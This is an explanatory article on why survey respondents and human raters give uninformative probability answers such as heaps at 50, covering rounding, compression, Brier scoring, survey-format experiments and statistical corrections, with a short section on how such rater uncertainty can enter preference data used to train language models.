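# Uninformative and hedged answers from human raters and language models

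## What makes a probability answer uninformative

Surveys, forecasting contests and some AI training projects ask people for probabilities, such as the percent chance that they will live to 75, that share prices will rise within a year, or that a cell in a microscope image is cancerous. Economists have asked large samples such questions since the early 1990s, usually on a scale from 0 to 100, because a graded answer carries more information than a yes or no. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018), in *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, cite panel data in which people's stated chances of survival predict who survives. But people answer "50" very often, and in many settings they also pull their other answers toward the middle. Both habits make the answers less informative, and both can appear in the human judgments that developers use to train AI systems.

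Answers of exactly 50 are common in the raw data. Gouret (2015), in *What can we learn from the fifties?*, collected figures from large US surveys, including the Health and Retirement Study, which interviews older Americans every two years. In its 1998 wave, 32 percent of the answers to a question about future double-digit inflation were exactly 50. Three surveys from the 2000s asked for the chance that share prices would be higher in a year, and 21 to 23 percent of the answers in each were exactly 50.

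An answer of 50 can mean several things, and nobody can tell which from the number alone. One person says 50 about share prices after concluding that a rise and a fall are equally likely. Another thinks the chance is about 45 but prefers a round number. A third has no idea and says "fifty-fifty" as a figure of speech. Interviewers for the Health and Retirement Study eventually began asking people who answered 50 to the question about living to 75 whether they meant that living and dying were about equally likely or were "just unsure about the chances". About two-thirds chose "just unsure", according to *Estimating Second Order Probability Beliefs from Subjective Survival Data* (Hudomiet and Willis, 2012). That share is a little less conclusive than it looks, since a person can believe that the odds are roughly even and also feel unsure about them, and the follow-up made people pick one.

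Survey researchers use the term epistemic uncertainty for not knowing what the chance is, as opposed to believing that it is even. Even a badly informed person knows something about most yes-or-no survey questions, so complete ignorance rarely justifies an answer of 50. In the 2002 wave, interviewers asked people in their late eighties about their chance of reaching 100. Hudomiet and Willis report that 16 percent of the answers from people over 84 were 50, although the real chances at those ages are low.

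### Heaps, rounding and compression

An answer is uninformative if it would have been the same whatever the truth or the respondent's evidence. This depends on how the respondent arrived at the number, so a 50 is not always uninformative, and other numbers, such as 20, can be. In Gouret's data, interviewers asked people for the lowest and highest amounts that $1,000 in a share fund might be worth a year later, and then for the percent chance that it would be worth more than various sums. Someone who named $600 and $1,100 was next asked about the chance of ending above $500. Since that person had just put the worst case at $600, the answer should be near 100. An answer of 50 is too low to come from the same belief, and 20 is even further off. Gouret found many 50s that conflicted with the stated range in this way, and a fair number of other round numbers that did too.

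A heap at 50 means that more people answer exactly 50 than the neighbouring values would suggest. For example, there is a heap if 8 percent of a sample say 40, 24 percent say 50 and 9 percent say 60. *What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues, 2002) calls this a "blip". The size of the heap does not show how many answers are uninformative, because some people who say 50 mean it and uninformative answers can also occur at other values.

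Rounding produces part of the heap. Manski and Molinari, in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (2010), describe it as reporting one value for any real number within an interval. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018), in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, compared each respondent's answers across seven waves of the Health and Retirement Study. About half rounded more coarsely in the centre of the scale than near 0 and 100, while only about 5 percent did the reverse. Someone in the first group may distinguish 1 percent from 3 and still report 45 as 50. For somebody who rounds everything to 0, 50 or 100, a 50 could stand for any belief between 25 and 75. People may round to keep the conversation simple or because they have only a rough idea to report, and Giustinelli and colleagues state that response patterns cannot settle which.

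Reports are compressed when they rise with the true value, but too slowly, so that low values are overstated and high ones understated. For example, a person says 30 where 10 would be right and 70 where 90 would be right. Psychologists call raters' tendency to avoid the ends of a scale central tendency bias, and it usually appears in data as compression. Hedging means reporting a value nearer the middle than one's own evidence supports. Saying that a person hedged is a stronger claim than saying that their reports are compressed, because it is a claim about how the reports differ from the person's evidence. A person whose weak evidence supports an answer of 70 is not hedging by saying 70, even if a better-informed person would have said 90.

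Neither habit is universal. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged the probability that white blood cells were cancerous, and almost half of their initial answers were either 10 percent or lower or 90 percent or higher. They were right only about 70 percent of the time, so their answers were far too extreme. Answers can also cluster at 50 even when most are at the extremes. Across all the probability questions in the 1998 Health and Retirement Study, Hudomiet and Willis count 15 percent of answers at 50 and 52 percent at either 0 or 100.

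### Scoring the answers

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. For example, events to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 70 percent chance happen 70 percent of the time. Resolution is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. A forecaster can have either one without the other.

The Brier score combines them. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) because he wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to state anything except what they believed. In its modern form, it is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over questions, so lower is better. Brier added the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain" together, so his scores run from 0 to 2, twice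 the modern ones. He used "hedging" to mean gaming the scoring system, which is not its meaning here.

If an event has a true chance *q* and the forecaster reports *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The left-hand term comes from the randomness of the event, which the forecaster can't control. The right-hand term is the penalty for reporting something other than the true chance, and it is zero only when *p* equals *q*. For a fair coin the left-hand term is 0.25, so a forecast of 50% scores 0.25, and no other forecast has a better expected score.

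In an invented set of events, half have a true chance of 90 percent and half have a true chance of 10 percent. The luck term is 0.09 for every event, so a forecaster who gives the true chances scores 0.09. One who says 70 percent for the likely events and 30 percent for the unlikely ones is off by 20 points each time, which adds 0.2², or 0.04, for a total of 0.13. One who always says 50 percent is off by 40 points and scores 0.25. The last forecaster says 50 percent on a random half of the events and gives the true chance on the rest, and so scores the average of 0.25 and 0.09, or 0.17.

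| Habit | Average report when the chance is 90 | Average report when the chance is 10 | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Says 70 and 30 | 70 | 30 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Says 50 on a random half | 70 | 30 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Always says 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The calibration and resolution columns come from a standard way of splitting the score, which the meteorologists Zhu and Ebert set out. The score equals calibration error, minus resolution, plus a term for how variable the events are, which is 0.25 here because half of the events happen.

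A forecaster who always answers 50 percent has no calibration error if half of the events happen. If one event in five happens, the same is true of a forecaster who always answers 20 percent. So calibration alone does not catch an uninformative answer. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) already treats it as common knowledge that reliable forecasts are easy to produce if they need not carry information, and *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) makes the same point about a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day.

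*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives a case in which calibration favours the less informative forecast. A hundred cardinals enter a conclave and one becomes pope. Giving each of them a 1 percent chance is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed observer gives 10 percent to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5 percent to everyone else. This forecast is worse calibrated, because one in five of the front-runners won rather than one in ten. The Brier score, where lower is better, narrowly favours the informed observer, at about 0.0085 against 0.0099.

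A model can also give poor probabilities even when it has real information about which hypotheses are true. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tested AI models on scientific hypotheses, half of which the evidence had supported. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked a supported hypothesis above an unsupported one roughly three times in four, but their Brier scores were not significantly better than those of a forecaster who answers 50% every time.

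In the table's two middle rows, the person who says 70 and 30 and the person who says 50 half the time have identical average reports. A plot of average answers against true chances shows the same flattened line for both, so a reader may label both "compression". But only the 70-and-30 forecaster keeps all the resolution of the truthful one, and a reader who knows the habit can undo it by reading every 70 as a 90 and every 30 as a 10. Forecasting teams make this kind of correction, which they call extremising. Zhu and Ebert give the general rule that statistical correction can always repair calibration but cannot improve resolution.

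The same correction slightly worsens the score of the person with the random 50s, from 0.17 to about 0.175. It pushes answers away from 50, so the 50s themselves don't change, and a typical formula that turns 70 into 90 also turns an accurate 90 into more than 99. Choosing the right remedy requires looking at the full distribution of answers, which cluster at 30 and 70 for one forecaster and at 10, 50 and 90 for the other. Most real samples mix the two habits, and people who shrink some answers more than others also lose resolution.

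Hudomiet and Willis warn that a heap of answers at 50 percent distorts averages most when the true chance is close to 0 or 100 percent. Suppose a group's real chance of reaching age 100 is 5 percent, and 16 percent of its members say 50 while everyone else answers correctly. The average answer is then about 12 percent, more than double the true figure.

### How human judgments train a language model

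A language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, first learns to predict text. This makes it fluent but not especially helpful, so developers add a stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback. They show people a request and two possible responses and ask which response is better, or ask them to rate one response on a scale such as 1 to 5. Some forms let raters choose a tie. Developers use these judgments, called preference data, to train a reward model, a separate program that gives each response to a request a single score, higher for the sort of response that raters preferred. The language model then writes many responses, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

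A rater in such a project faces much the same problem as a survey respondent. Someone who cannot judge between two long answers about tax law may click "tie", give both a 3, or pick one at random. A tie from this rater looks exactly like one from a tax lawyer who compared the answers and found them equally good. The reward model learns from both records and applies what it learned to responses that no human sees. Some evidence suggests that a trained system can pick up human levels of certainty. The image classifier in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* learned from people's probability judgments about blood cells, after its developers had recalibrated those judgments. It was right about 94 percent of the time, but its stated probabilities were cautious, closer to a human level of certainty than to its own accuracy. Choosing between two chatbot responses is different from stating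 a probability, though, so the claim needs separate evidence for language models.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

In survey experiments, researchers randomly assign people to different question wordings or response scales. If the share of 50s differs between groups, the wording or scale caused the difference, though the experiment may not show which version came closer to people's real beliefs. Statistical studies of large surveys can estimate how many 50s in a whole population mean "I don't know", but only with assumptions about how a person with a real belief would answer. Neither method measures compression well, because nobody knows a respondent's true chance of living to 75. In laboratory experiments, researchers avoid this problem by setting the true value themselves, but the tasks are not much like a survey or a rating job.

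Researchers can work out in theory what a reward model would learn from raters who are unsure in a specified way, but the result is only as good as the assumptions about those raters. Audits of real preference datasets count ties and middling ratings. These counts don't distinguish careless ties from deserved ones, though several independent ratings of the same pair can help. Tests of the models themselves are clearest on questions with known answers, where researchers can compare a model's stated probability of being right with how often it is right. When a model grades essays or chatbot responses, there is usually no true grade to compare with, so researchers rely on human grades, which may also be biased toward the middle. Forecasts of real events can be checked against what happened, but each event has only one outcome, so it takes many questions to distinguish a cautious forecaster from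 one with no useful information.

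## Survey experiments that change how the question is asked

In several surveys in the 1990s, people estimated the chance of fairly unlikely events, such as dying of breast cancer, and their answers still clustered at 50%. In two studies, Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999, *Fifty-fifty=50%?*) traced this clustering to the open-ended format, in which respondents see no scale and have to come up with a number between 0 and 100. The clustering disappeared when respondents were given a scale with the possible answers marked on it.

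Their explanation is that English speakers use "fifty-fifty" to mean that they have no idea, as well as to describe even odds such as a coin toss. When someone who has never thought about their risk of breast cancer is asked about the chances, the phrase comes to mind. They answer "fifty-fifty", or just "fifty", and the survey records a probability of 50 percent. The phrase is less likely to come to mind when respondents see a scale and have to choose a place on it. Interviews support this explanation: people who thought aloud while answering open-ended questions commonly used "fifty-fifty" to express uncertainty and not as a number.

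A later experiment with 1,202 people also points to verbal thinking as a source of the heap at 50. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, presented chances in words, numbers or both, and the heap was less of a problem when numbers were present. However, their participants were interpreting someone else's judgment rather than reporting their own.

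### What makes the heap larger

How often people use the "50" idiom depends on the question, which suggests that it isn't only a slip of the tongue. In *Verbal and numerical expressions of probability*, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2000) found that a large sample of adolescents and adults said 50 more often for events they felt they had little control over. Children, less educated adults and people who were less comfortable with numbers also said 50 more often.

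People also gave fewer 50s when the question asked about a percentage of a population than when it asked about the risk to one individual. This fits the idiom account, since "fifty-fifty" is a natural reply to "Will it happen to you?" and an odd one to "What percentage of smokers does it happen to?" But the two questions also differ in difficulty. A smoker may have read what share of smokers get lung cancer and have no idea whether their own risk is higher or lower. So the population wording may produce fewer 50s partly because it asks for something people know.

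### Asking people what they meant

Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 people for their chance of living or dying in the next ten years, then asked whether their answer was a good estimate or they did not know the chances. The Health and Retirement Study had asked a similar follow-up question only of people who said 50%. Bruine de Bruin and Carman also asked it about other answers, and found that people explained a 50% as "don't know" more often than other numbers.

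Less educated and less numerate respondents again gave more 50s. Their more frequent "don't know" explanations statistically accounted for this link, which suggests that they say 50 more often because they more often don't know the chance, and not, for example, because they have a stronger preference for round numbers. The "don't know" answers were also worse, in that they correlated more weakly with age, illness and visits to specialists, all of which should be related to a person's chance of dying.

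People might invent an explanation after the fact, and a respondent who has just said 50 may find "don't know" the easiest one to give. The researchers' next study rules out the related worry that the follow-up itself changes the numbers. The random half of the sample who were asked follow-ups used 50 about as often as the other half. In that study, "No one can know the chances" made up 64 percent of the explanations for all answers, not just 50, among respondents with below-median numeracy, and 51 percent among the more numerate. Many people evidently give a number other than 50 even though they think nobody can know the chance.

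### A blank box and a line on the screen

Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) ran by far the largest of the format experiments. They randomly assigned 5,366 members of a Dutch internet panel to one of three ways of answering 18 probability questions, mostly about death, flu and heart disease. One group typed a number into a blank box. Another clicked on a horizontal line from 0 to 100 percent. The third used the same line, but after they clicked, a magnifier enlarged the half percentage point on either side so that they could refine their answer.

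The computer recorded clicks on the line to two decimal places, but hardly anybody typed a decimal into the box. A click at 50.21 therefore did not count as a 50, which exaggerates the effect of the line. To address this, Bruine de Bruin and Carman also rounded every answer to the nearest whole number.

| How people answered | 50s as recorded | 50s after rounding | 0s as recorded | 0s after rounding |
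|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank box | 13% | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| Line | 3% | 9% | 1% | 5% |
| Line with magnifier | 1% | 8% | 2% | 8% |

The rounded figures are the fairer comparison, and on those the line removed about a third of the 50s. Even this may overstate the line's effect, because someone who aims for the middle and lands on 51 is still not counted. And 9 percent is a large share for one value out of 101. So the heap at 50 only shrank in this experiment, whereas in 1999 it disappeared. The 1999 scale displayed explicit options, which may work differently from a continuous line.

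The phrase "fifty-fifty" cannot explain why people type 0 into a box, yet the share of 0s fell from 13 percent with the box to 5 percent with the line, a bigger drop than for the 50s. People may give convenient numbers of every kind when they face a blank box. Hudomiet and Willis go further and base their statistical model on the idea that answers of 0, 50 and 100 all indicate high uncertainty about the chance. The Dutch data give that idea a little support, because people who explained an answer with "No one can know the chances" were slightly more likely to have said 50, and also slightly more likely to have said 0. The idiom is probably only one of several reasons why an open-ended question draws so many 50s.

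The format made the most difference to less numerate respondents. With the box, 50 made up 15 percent of their answers and 10 percent of more numerate respondents' answers. With the line, after rounding, the shares were 10 and 7 percent. Respondents rated the two versions of the survey about equally. Bruine de Bruin and Carman recommend the line over both alternatives.

### Repairing data already collected

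A better scale can't fix open-ended answers that have already been collected, so Bruine de Bruin and colleagues devised two procedures in 2002 for adjusting them. Each uses the distribution of the other answers to estimate how many people would have said 50 if they had seen a numeric scale, treats the remaining 50s as surplus, and moves the surplus to other values. They checked both procedures against some of their own earlier data, then applied them to the judgments of experts on groundwater pollution and bioremediation, the use of living organisms to clean up contaminated sites. Decision analysts use such judgments in risk models.

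The way an analyst redistributes the surplus 50s can greatly change the average. Suppose she asks 100 experts for the chance that a pollutant will spread beyond a site. If 25 say 50 and the other 75 answers average 10, the overall average is 20. She judges that only 5 of the 50s fit the rest of the distribution, so she has 20 to move. If she spreads them evenly from 0 to 100, the overall average stays at 20, because the moved answers still average 50. If she spreads them in the same pattern as the 80 answers she trusts, it falls to 12.5.

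The first choice, spreading the surplus answers evenly, assumes they come from people with nothing to report. The second assumes they come from people who share the other respondents' beliefs but failed to state them. Researchers compared answers to the same questions with and without a visible scale. The results suggested that people who use 50 as a figure of speech rather than a probability would pick any number from 0 to 100 if shown the scale. This favours something like the even spread, which improves the shape of the distribution but does not correct its average.

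Redistribution also works only on groups. It can estimate that 20 of the 25 fifties are surplus but can't identify which 20, so an analyst who relies on a single hydrologist still has to ask what the hydrologist meant.

### Whether a belief lies behind the 50

Someone who would have said 50 but clicks on 12 instead may have believed all along that the event was unlikely, and the line helped them say so. Or they may have had no idea and clicked somewhere. Both reduce the number of 50s, so a drop in that number doesn't show which happened. If guessing is the more common reason, the data may even become harder to use, because an analyst has reason to suspect a 50 but not a 12.

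If people had been answering 50 when they believed the chance was low, and the line led them to report those beliefs, average answers for unlikely events should have been lower with the line than with the box. In the Dutch experiment they were mostly higher. The average stated chance of getting heart disease within five years was 14.5 percent with the box and 17.6 percent with the line. For a likely event, recovering from flu within two weeks after having had a flu shot, the average fell from 68.8 percent with the box to 64.1 percent with the line.

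Bruine de Bruin and Carman found no systematic differences between the averages, but for 16 of the 18 questions the average was closer to 50 with the line than with the box. Many of these gaps are tiny, and the same people answered all the questions, so the count is weaker evidence than it looks. Part of the shift must also come from the loss of zeros and hundreds. Still, there is no sign that the line corrected people's overestimates of rare events. Their average estimate of the chance that they would catch flu and die of it that winter, if they skipped the shot, was about 12 percent with the box and 14 percent with the line. For most adults, the real risk is far below 1 percent.

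Answering on a line may even draw people toward the middle. In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, British respondents greatly overestimated the chance of dying after infection, and many put it at 5 to 20 percent for a person with no risk factors. The researchers think it likely that for many people an "average" risk feels like 50 percent or the middle of a slider, and several participants' written comments fit that explanation. Someone who reasons this way believes the risk is ordinary and expresses that belief by clicking near the middle. There could therefore be fewer answers at exactly 50 but more compression toward the middle.

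Some people still answer 50 to mean "I don't know" when they can see a labelled scale. *Interpretation of the "50%" Responses of Men Judging Prostate Cancer Risks* (Hamm, Bard and colleagues, 2005) analysed the answers of 316 men aged 40 to 70, who judged risks on a labelled probability scale before and after a lesson about prostate cancer screening. Men who more often chose "don't know" on a separate knowledge test also gave more 50s, with a correlation of 0.24 before the lesson and 0.20 after it (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). After the lesson, the men knew more and answered 50 less often. The correlations are modest, so many of the 50s must have had other causes. In Gouret's share-price data, an estimated 65 percent or more of the 50s carried no information. That is about twice the fraction that the line removed in the Dutch experiment, though the questions and the people were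 different.

The best evidence for hidden beliefs comes from what the Dutch researchers call validity, which is how strongly the answers correlate with things they should be related to. For example, older people should report a higher chance of dying, and people who think they are likely to catch flu without a shot should be more likely to get one. Four months later, the researchers asked respondents whether they had gotten a flu shot.

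| Stated chance | Compared with | Blank box | Line | Line with magnifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dying within 10 years | Age | 0.43 | 0.49* | 0.47 |
| Dying within 20 years | Age | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Flu without a shot | Getting a shot later | 0.27 | 0.38* | 0.31 |
| Heart disease without aspirin | Already taking aspirin | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.35 |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the blank box. In the two lower rows, the researchers held constant the chance people gave with the shot or the aspirin. Of the study's 16 correlations, the line did significantly better than the box in seven, six of them about flu, and significantly worse in none.

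Bruine de Bruin and Carman conclude that the visual scales did not add noise and may have helped people express their judgments. The flu results are hard to explain if people who didn't know the answer just clicked at random points on the line, because random answers would weaken a correlation. The improvement may have come from asking the flu questions in pairs, with and without a shot. Someone who believes the shot helps a little may type 50 for both, but on a line can easily click slightly lower for the chance with the shot. If so, the line revealed people's beliefs about the difference between the two chances, but not necessarily about either chance. However, the heart disease questions also came in pairs and showed no such improvement.

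The correlations that did not change are weaker evidence. Suppose 10 percent of a group know nothing about their chance of dying within ten years, and among everyone else the correlation between answers and age is 0.50. The correlation for the whole group is about 0.45 if the uninformed people all answer 50, and about 0.42 if they pick numbers at random. Both figures assume that the informed answers have roughly the average and spread found in the Dutch study. With some 1,760 people in each group, a gap of up to about 0.05 can easily arise by chance. So even if the line had led the uninformed 10 percent to pick random numbers instead of 50, a comparison like this one would probably not have detected it.

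Correlations also ignore the level of the answers. If everyone moved their answer halfway toward 50, every correlation in the table would stay the same, although the answers would badly overstate rare events. This is why the flu answers can do well on validity when the average stated risk of death is so far off. A correlation also treats a five-point gap as the same size everywhere on the scale, but *Apparent age and gender differences in survival optimism* (Comerford, 2021) argues that a five-point change in the answer reflects a larger change in belief at some points on the percentage scale than at others.

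The experiments show that the question format causes part of the heap of answers at 50, and the flu results suggest that some people who would have typed 50 had something more informative to report. Nobody has shown that the rest held a belief that a different format could have elicited.

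## Statistical studies of how many 50s mean "I don't know"

Other researchers have used existing survey answers to estimate how many 50s carry no information. Two of these estimates differ widely, and much of the gap comes from the topics of the questions and from what each study counts as rounding. *Nonresponse and Focal Point Answers to Subjective Probability Questions* (Kleinjans and van Soest, 2010) finds that rounding explains almost all of the 50s on three of four questions in the Health and Retirement Study. Gouret finds that at least 65 percent of the 50s about share prices in American telephone surveys from 1999 to 2001 carry no information, and that these 50s make up at most 70 percent of the uninformative answers he could identify.

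### Inferring empty 50s from the other answers

Kleinjans and van Soest used seven waves of the Health and Retirement Study, from 1994 to 2006. They studied respondents' answers to four questions about their chances of receiving an inheritance within ten years, leaving an inheritance worth at least $10,000, working full-time past 62, and having a work-limiting health problem within ten years.

They assume that people answer in two steps. A respondent first declines to answer, gives a "focal" 50 unrelated to the chance in question, or decides to report a belief. Someone who reports a belief then rounds it to the nearest 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50. A person who believes the chance is 38% might say 38, 40 or 50.

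Nobody can tell from a single 50 how the respondent arrived at it, so the estimate relies on the other answers. Suppose that beliefs range evenly from 0 to 100, and that a fifth of respondents round to the nearest 50. Those with beliefs below 25 say 0, those between 25 and 75 say 50, and the rest say 100. Rounding then adds 10 percentage points to the 50s, 5 to the 0s and 5 to the 100s. Coarse rounding therefore can't explain a histogram with a tall peak at 50 and no surplus at 0 or 100. Kleinjans and van Soest attribute the surplus at 50 in such cases to focal answers.

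The table gives their estimates for the latest wave in which each question appeared. The two middle columns are percentages of everyone asked, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Question | All 50s | Focal 50s (estimated) | Focal share of the 50s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health will limit work | 31.8% | 22.1% | 70% |
| Working full-time past 62 | 14.7% | 4.5% | 31% |
| Receiving an inheritance | 3.9% | 0.5% | 14% |
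| Leaving $10,000 or more | 6.7% | 0.05% | 1% |

"Almost all" is fair for the two inheritance questions but overstates the result for the question about working past 62. The exception, the health question, received more 50s than the other three combined. If each question is weighted equally, nearly half of all the 50s in the table are focal.

A 50 can also carry little information when the respondent has rounded to the nearest 50. Kleinjans and van Soest estimate that 16 percent of respondents rounded this coarsely on the question about leaving $10,000, and 11 percent on the question about working past 62.

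The estimates also depend on an assumption about how beliefs are distributed before people round them. Kleinjans and van Soest use a bell curve, cut off at 0 and 100, whose centre shifts with characteristics such as the respondent's age, health and wealth. This curve has no spike at 50, so if many people sincerely thought that their health was as likely as not to limit their work, the method would count some of them as focal. On the inheritance question, where most people say 0, the method could instead count too few 50s as focal. If the curve predicts too few sincere zeros, the method attributes the surplus to rounding to the nearest 50, and then attributes more of the 50s to rounding too.

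Some independent evidence supports the idea that focal 50s stand in for "don't know". Respondents who tended to decline a question over the years also tended to answer it with focal 50s. The correlation between the two tendencies was 0.48 on the health question and up to 0.97 on the others. On the health question, college graduates were about 8 percentage points less likely to give a focal 50 than otherwise similar people who had finished only high school.

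### Checking an answer against the same person's range

Gouret avoids assumptions about the shape of people's beliefs by checking each stated chance against the range the same person has just given for the $1,000 investment. In the earlier example, the respondent named $600 and $1,100. The midpoint is $850, so the interviewer uses a preset list of four sums, asking first about $500, then $900, $1,000 and $1,100.

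Gouret tests only the first answer, because it limits the later ones (the chance of ending above $900 can't be higher than the chance of ending above $500). He allows for people who use "lowest" loosely by assuming that this respondent may see up to a 10 percent chance of ending at or below $600. The chance of ending above $500 should then be between 90 and 100 percent. An answer of 95 is at most 5 points off and may well be a real belief. An answer of 70 is 20 to 30 points off, and Gouret calls it partially informative. An answer of 50 is 40 to 50 points off, and he counts anything at least 40 points off as uninformative.

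The test is uninformative when a respondent gives a range of $400 to $1,300. The midpoint is again $850 and the first sum is again $500, but $500 now lies inside the range, so without further assumptions any answer from 0 to 100 could fit.

Of 1,231 people who gave the necessary answers, 878 got a first sum outside their own range. In this group, 150 people said 50, and all of them failed the test, because anyone who says 50 fails when the right answer is near 0 or 100. Another 86 people said 50 but could not be tested. Gouret's 65 percent is therefore the share of 50s that he could test. That share was 63 percent in this sample and 66 percent among the 979 people with a complete and usable set of answers. It is a minimum for the share of 50s that mean "I don't know", since some of the untested 50s presumably meant that too.

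Every testable 50 fails, so how often people said 50 when their own range ruled it out is more informative. By Gouret's counts, 17 percent of people whose first sum was outside their range said 50, compared with 24 percent of people whose first sum was inside it, for whom 50 could be a sensible answer. If people said 50 only when they meant roughly even odds, the first figure should be close to zero.

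But people can also fail the test because they use "lowest possible" very loosely. Gouret (2016), in *On Probabilistic Expectations and Rounding in Surveys*, quotes a study of household income by the economists Dominitz and Manski. The median respondent in that study saw a 20 percent chance, still far below 50, of earning less than the "lowest possible" income they had just named.

In the first of the three surveys, about three-quarters of the people with uninformative answers were judging the chance of ending above $1,000, the sum invested. This is a more serious problem, because someone who thinks the fund may well stand still could name $1,000 as the lowest value and sincerely answer 50. Gouret's 10 percent allowance rules this out by assumption. A respondent who misheard the question would also fail the test, despite having a view about share prices.

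The 2016 paper applies a similar test to questions about people's income in the coming year and the Social Security benefits they expect at age 70. On both of these questions and the one about share prices, more than half of the 50s were "gross" rounding, meaning that the person could at best have given a wide range. Many other multiples of ten were also gross rounding.

### Asking people who say 50 what they meant

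The Health and Retirement Study uses a more direct method, which is to ask people whether their 50 means even odds or uncertainty. In 2008, interviewers asked this of everyone who said 50 about share prices. According to Gouret, 3,399 of the 15,727 respondents said 50, and 2,124 of those, or 62 percent, said they were unsure, close to the two-thirds found for the question about living to 75.

It is also close to Gouret's own figure, and he takes the match as a sign that his estimate is plausible. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because his percentage depends on how often the preset sums happened to fall outside people's ranges, and the two surveys were almost a decade apart and covered different age groups.

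Some researchers have used the follow-up to clean their data by discarding everyone who says 50 and then "unsure". But interviewers put the follow-up only to people who said 50, so an equally uninformative 20 or 80 stays in the data. Gouret's larger sample contains 240 uninformative answers, of which 150 are 50s and most of the others are multiples of five or ten. Removing those 50s would still leave 90 uninformative answers. This agrees with Bruine de Bruin and Carman's finding that people often explain numbers other than 50, too, by saying that nobody can know the chances.

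The 50s were 62 percent of the uninformative answers in the larger sample and 74 percent in the smaller one, so "at most 70 percent" is a rounded summary. These shares are also a little uncertain in the other direction, because the untested answers could change the proportion of 50s.

To test whether the leftover answers matter, Gouret used each person's four answers to estimate the return they expected and how risky they thought the investment was. In theory, people who see more risk should expect a higher return. In the first survey, differences in perceived risk explained only 11 percent of the variation in expected returns among the people he could classify. This rose to 43 percent when he dropped the uninformative 50s, and to over 60 percent when he dropped all the uninformative answers. But part of the increase is automatic, because anyone who puts the chance of ending above $1,000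 at 50 percent or less gets an expected return of zero or below from this calculation, whatever the risk. Removing these people strengthens the relationship between risk and return even if their answers were sincere.

### Replacing points with intervals

A third approach keeps every answer but treats each one as an interval rather than an exact number. In *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, Manski and Molinari infer how a person rounds from their other answers in the same survey. If someone gives a multiple of ten other than 0, 50 or 100 at least once, they can evidently distinguish 30 from 50, so their 50 is read as 45 to 55. If they also use numbers such as 35, the interval narrows to 47.5 to 52.5. If they only use 0, 50 and 100, the interval has to be far wider.

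Giustinelli and colleagues refined this rule using answers from 2002 to 2014, an average of about 107 per respondent. People often round more coarsely in the middle of the scale, so the researchers inferred one rounding habit for answers from 25 to 75 and another for answers below 25 or above 75. They did this separately for questions about health, personal finances and the general economy.

Giustinelli and colleagues give the example of a respondent whose four answers about personal finances are 5, 30, 60 and 85. Under the older rule, the 5 and the 85 are evidence that this person rounds to the nearest 5 everywhere, so the 30 is read as 27.5 to 32.5. Under the newer rule, the person rounds to the nearest 5 only in the tails and to the nearest 10 in the centre, so the 30 is read as 25 to 35. They also require two fairly precise answers, where the older rule required one, before they classify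 anyone as a fine rounder, because an interval that is too wide only makes the analysis vaguer, while one that is too narrow may leave out what the person believes.

Treating rounded answers as intervals prevents some false conclusions. Suppose two people believe 37 and 38 percent, and both round to the nearest 25. They will report 25 and 50, and an analyst who takes those answers at face value will see a large difference of opinion. The intervals place the first belief between 12.5 and 37.5 percent and the second between 37.5 and 62.5, so the two might be almost the same.

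But treating answers as intervals makes averages less precise. Suppose the average answer in a group is 40, 85 percent of people round to the nearest 10, and the other 15 percent round to the nearest 50. If nobody's answer is near 0 or 100, the true average could be anywhere from 32 to 48. The bounds Manski and Molinari got from their own data on survival chances were so wide that Kleinjans and van Soest call them uninformative.

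The interval method also assumes that people carry rounding habits from one question to another. There is good evidence that such habits exist. Giustinelli and colleagues sorted people into seven categories, from those who never gave a number to those who used figures such as 37, and about 80 percent were in the same or a neighbouring category two years later. But a 50 that means "I don't know" may depend more on the topic than on the person. Someone may give considered answers of 30 and 40 about the future of Medicare and Social Security, then say 50 about share prices because they have no idea. The method groups these questions together, so it treats that 50 as a belief between 45 and 55.

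In the group of questions that includes share prices, Giustinelli and colleagues classify about 68 percent of respondents as rounding to the nearest 10 or finer in the centre of the scale. If Gouret is right about share prices, many of these respondents' 50s need a much wider interval. Giustinelli and colleagues acknowledge that some of their intervals may miss the true belief, but argue that the risk is far greater when analysts take the numbers literally.

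Surveys could also ask for the range directly. Manski and Molinari tried this in an internet panel and found that people were willing to give ranges. Gouret favours the idea, as do Giustinelli and colleagues, because a respondent with only a vague notion could then say "30 to 70" instead of choosing a single number.

### Why the estimates differ

The topic of the question probably matters most. Across the questions Giustinelli and colleagues examined, the share of 50s ranged from 2 percent, for the chance of receiving $2,500 from other people within ten years, to 34 percent, for one stock market question. People usually know whether they have a wealthy living parent, and three-quarters of the answers about receiving an inheritance were 0 or 100. Few people know much about next year's share prices or their own health in ten years. Kleinjans and van Soest's estimate of 70 percent focal answers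 on the health question is consistent with Gouret's result for share prices.

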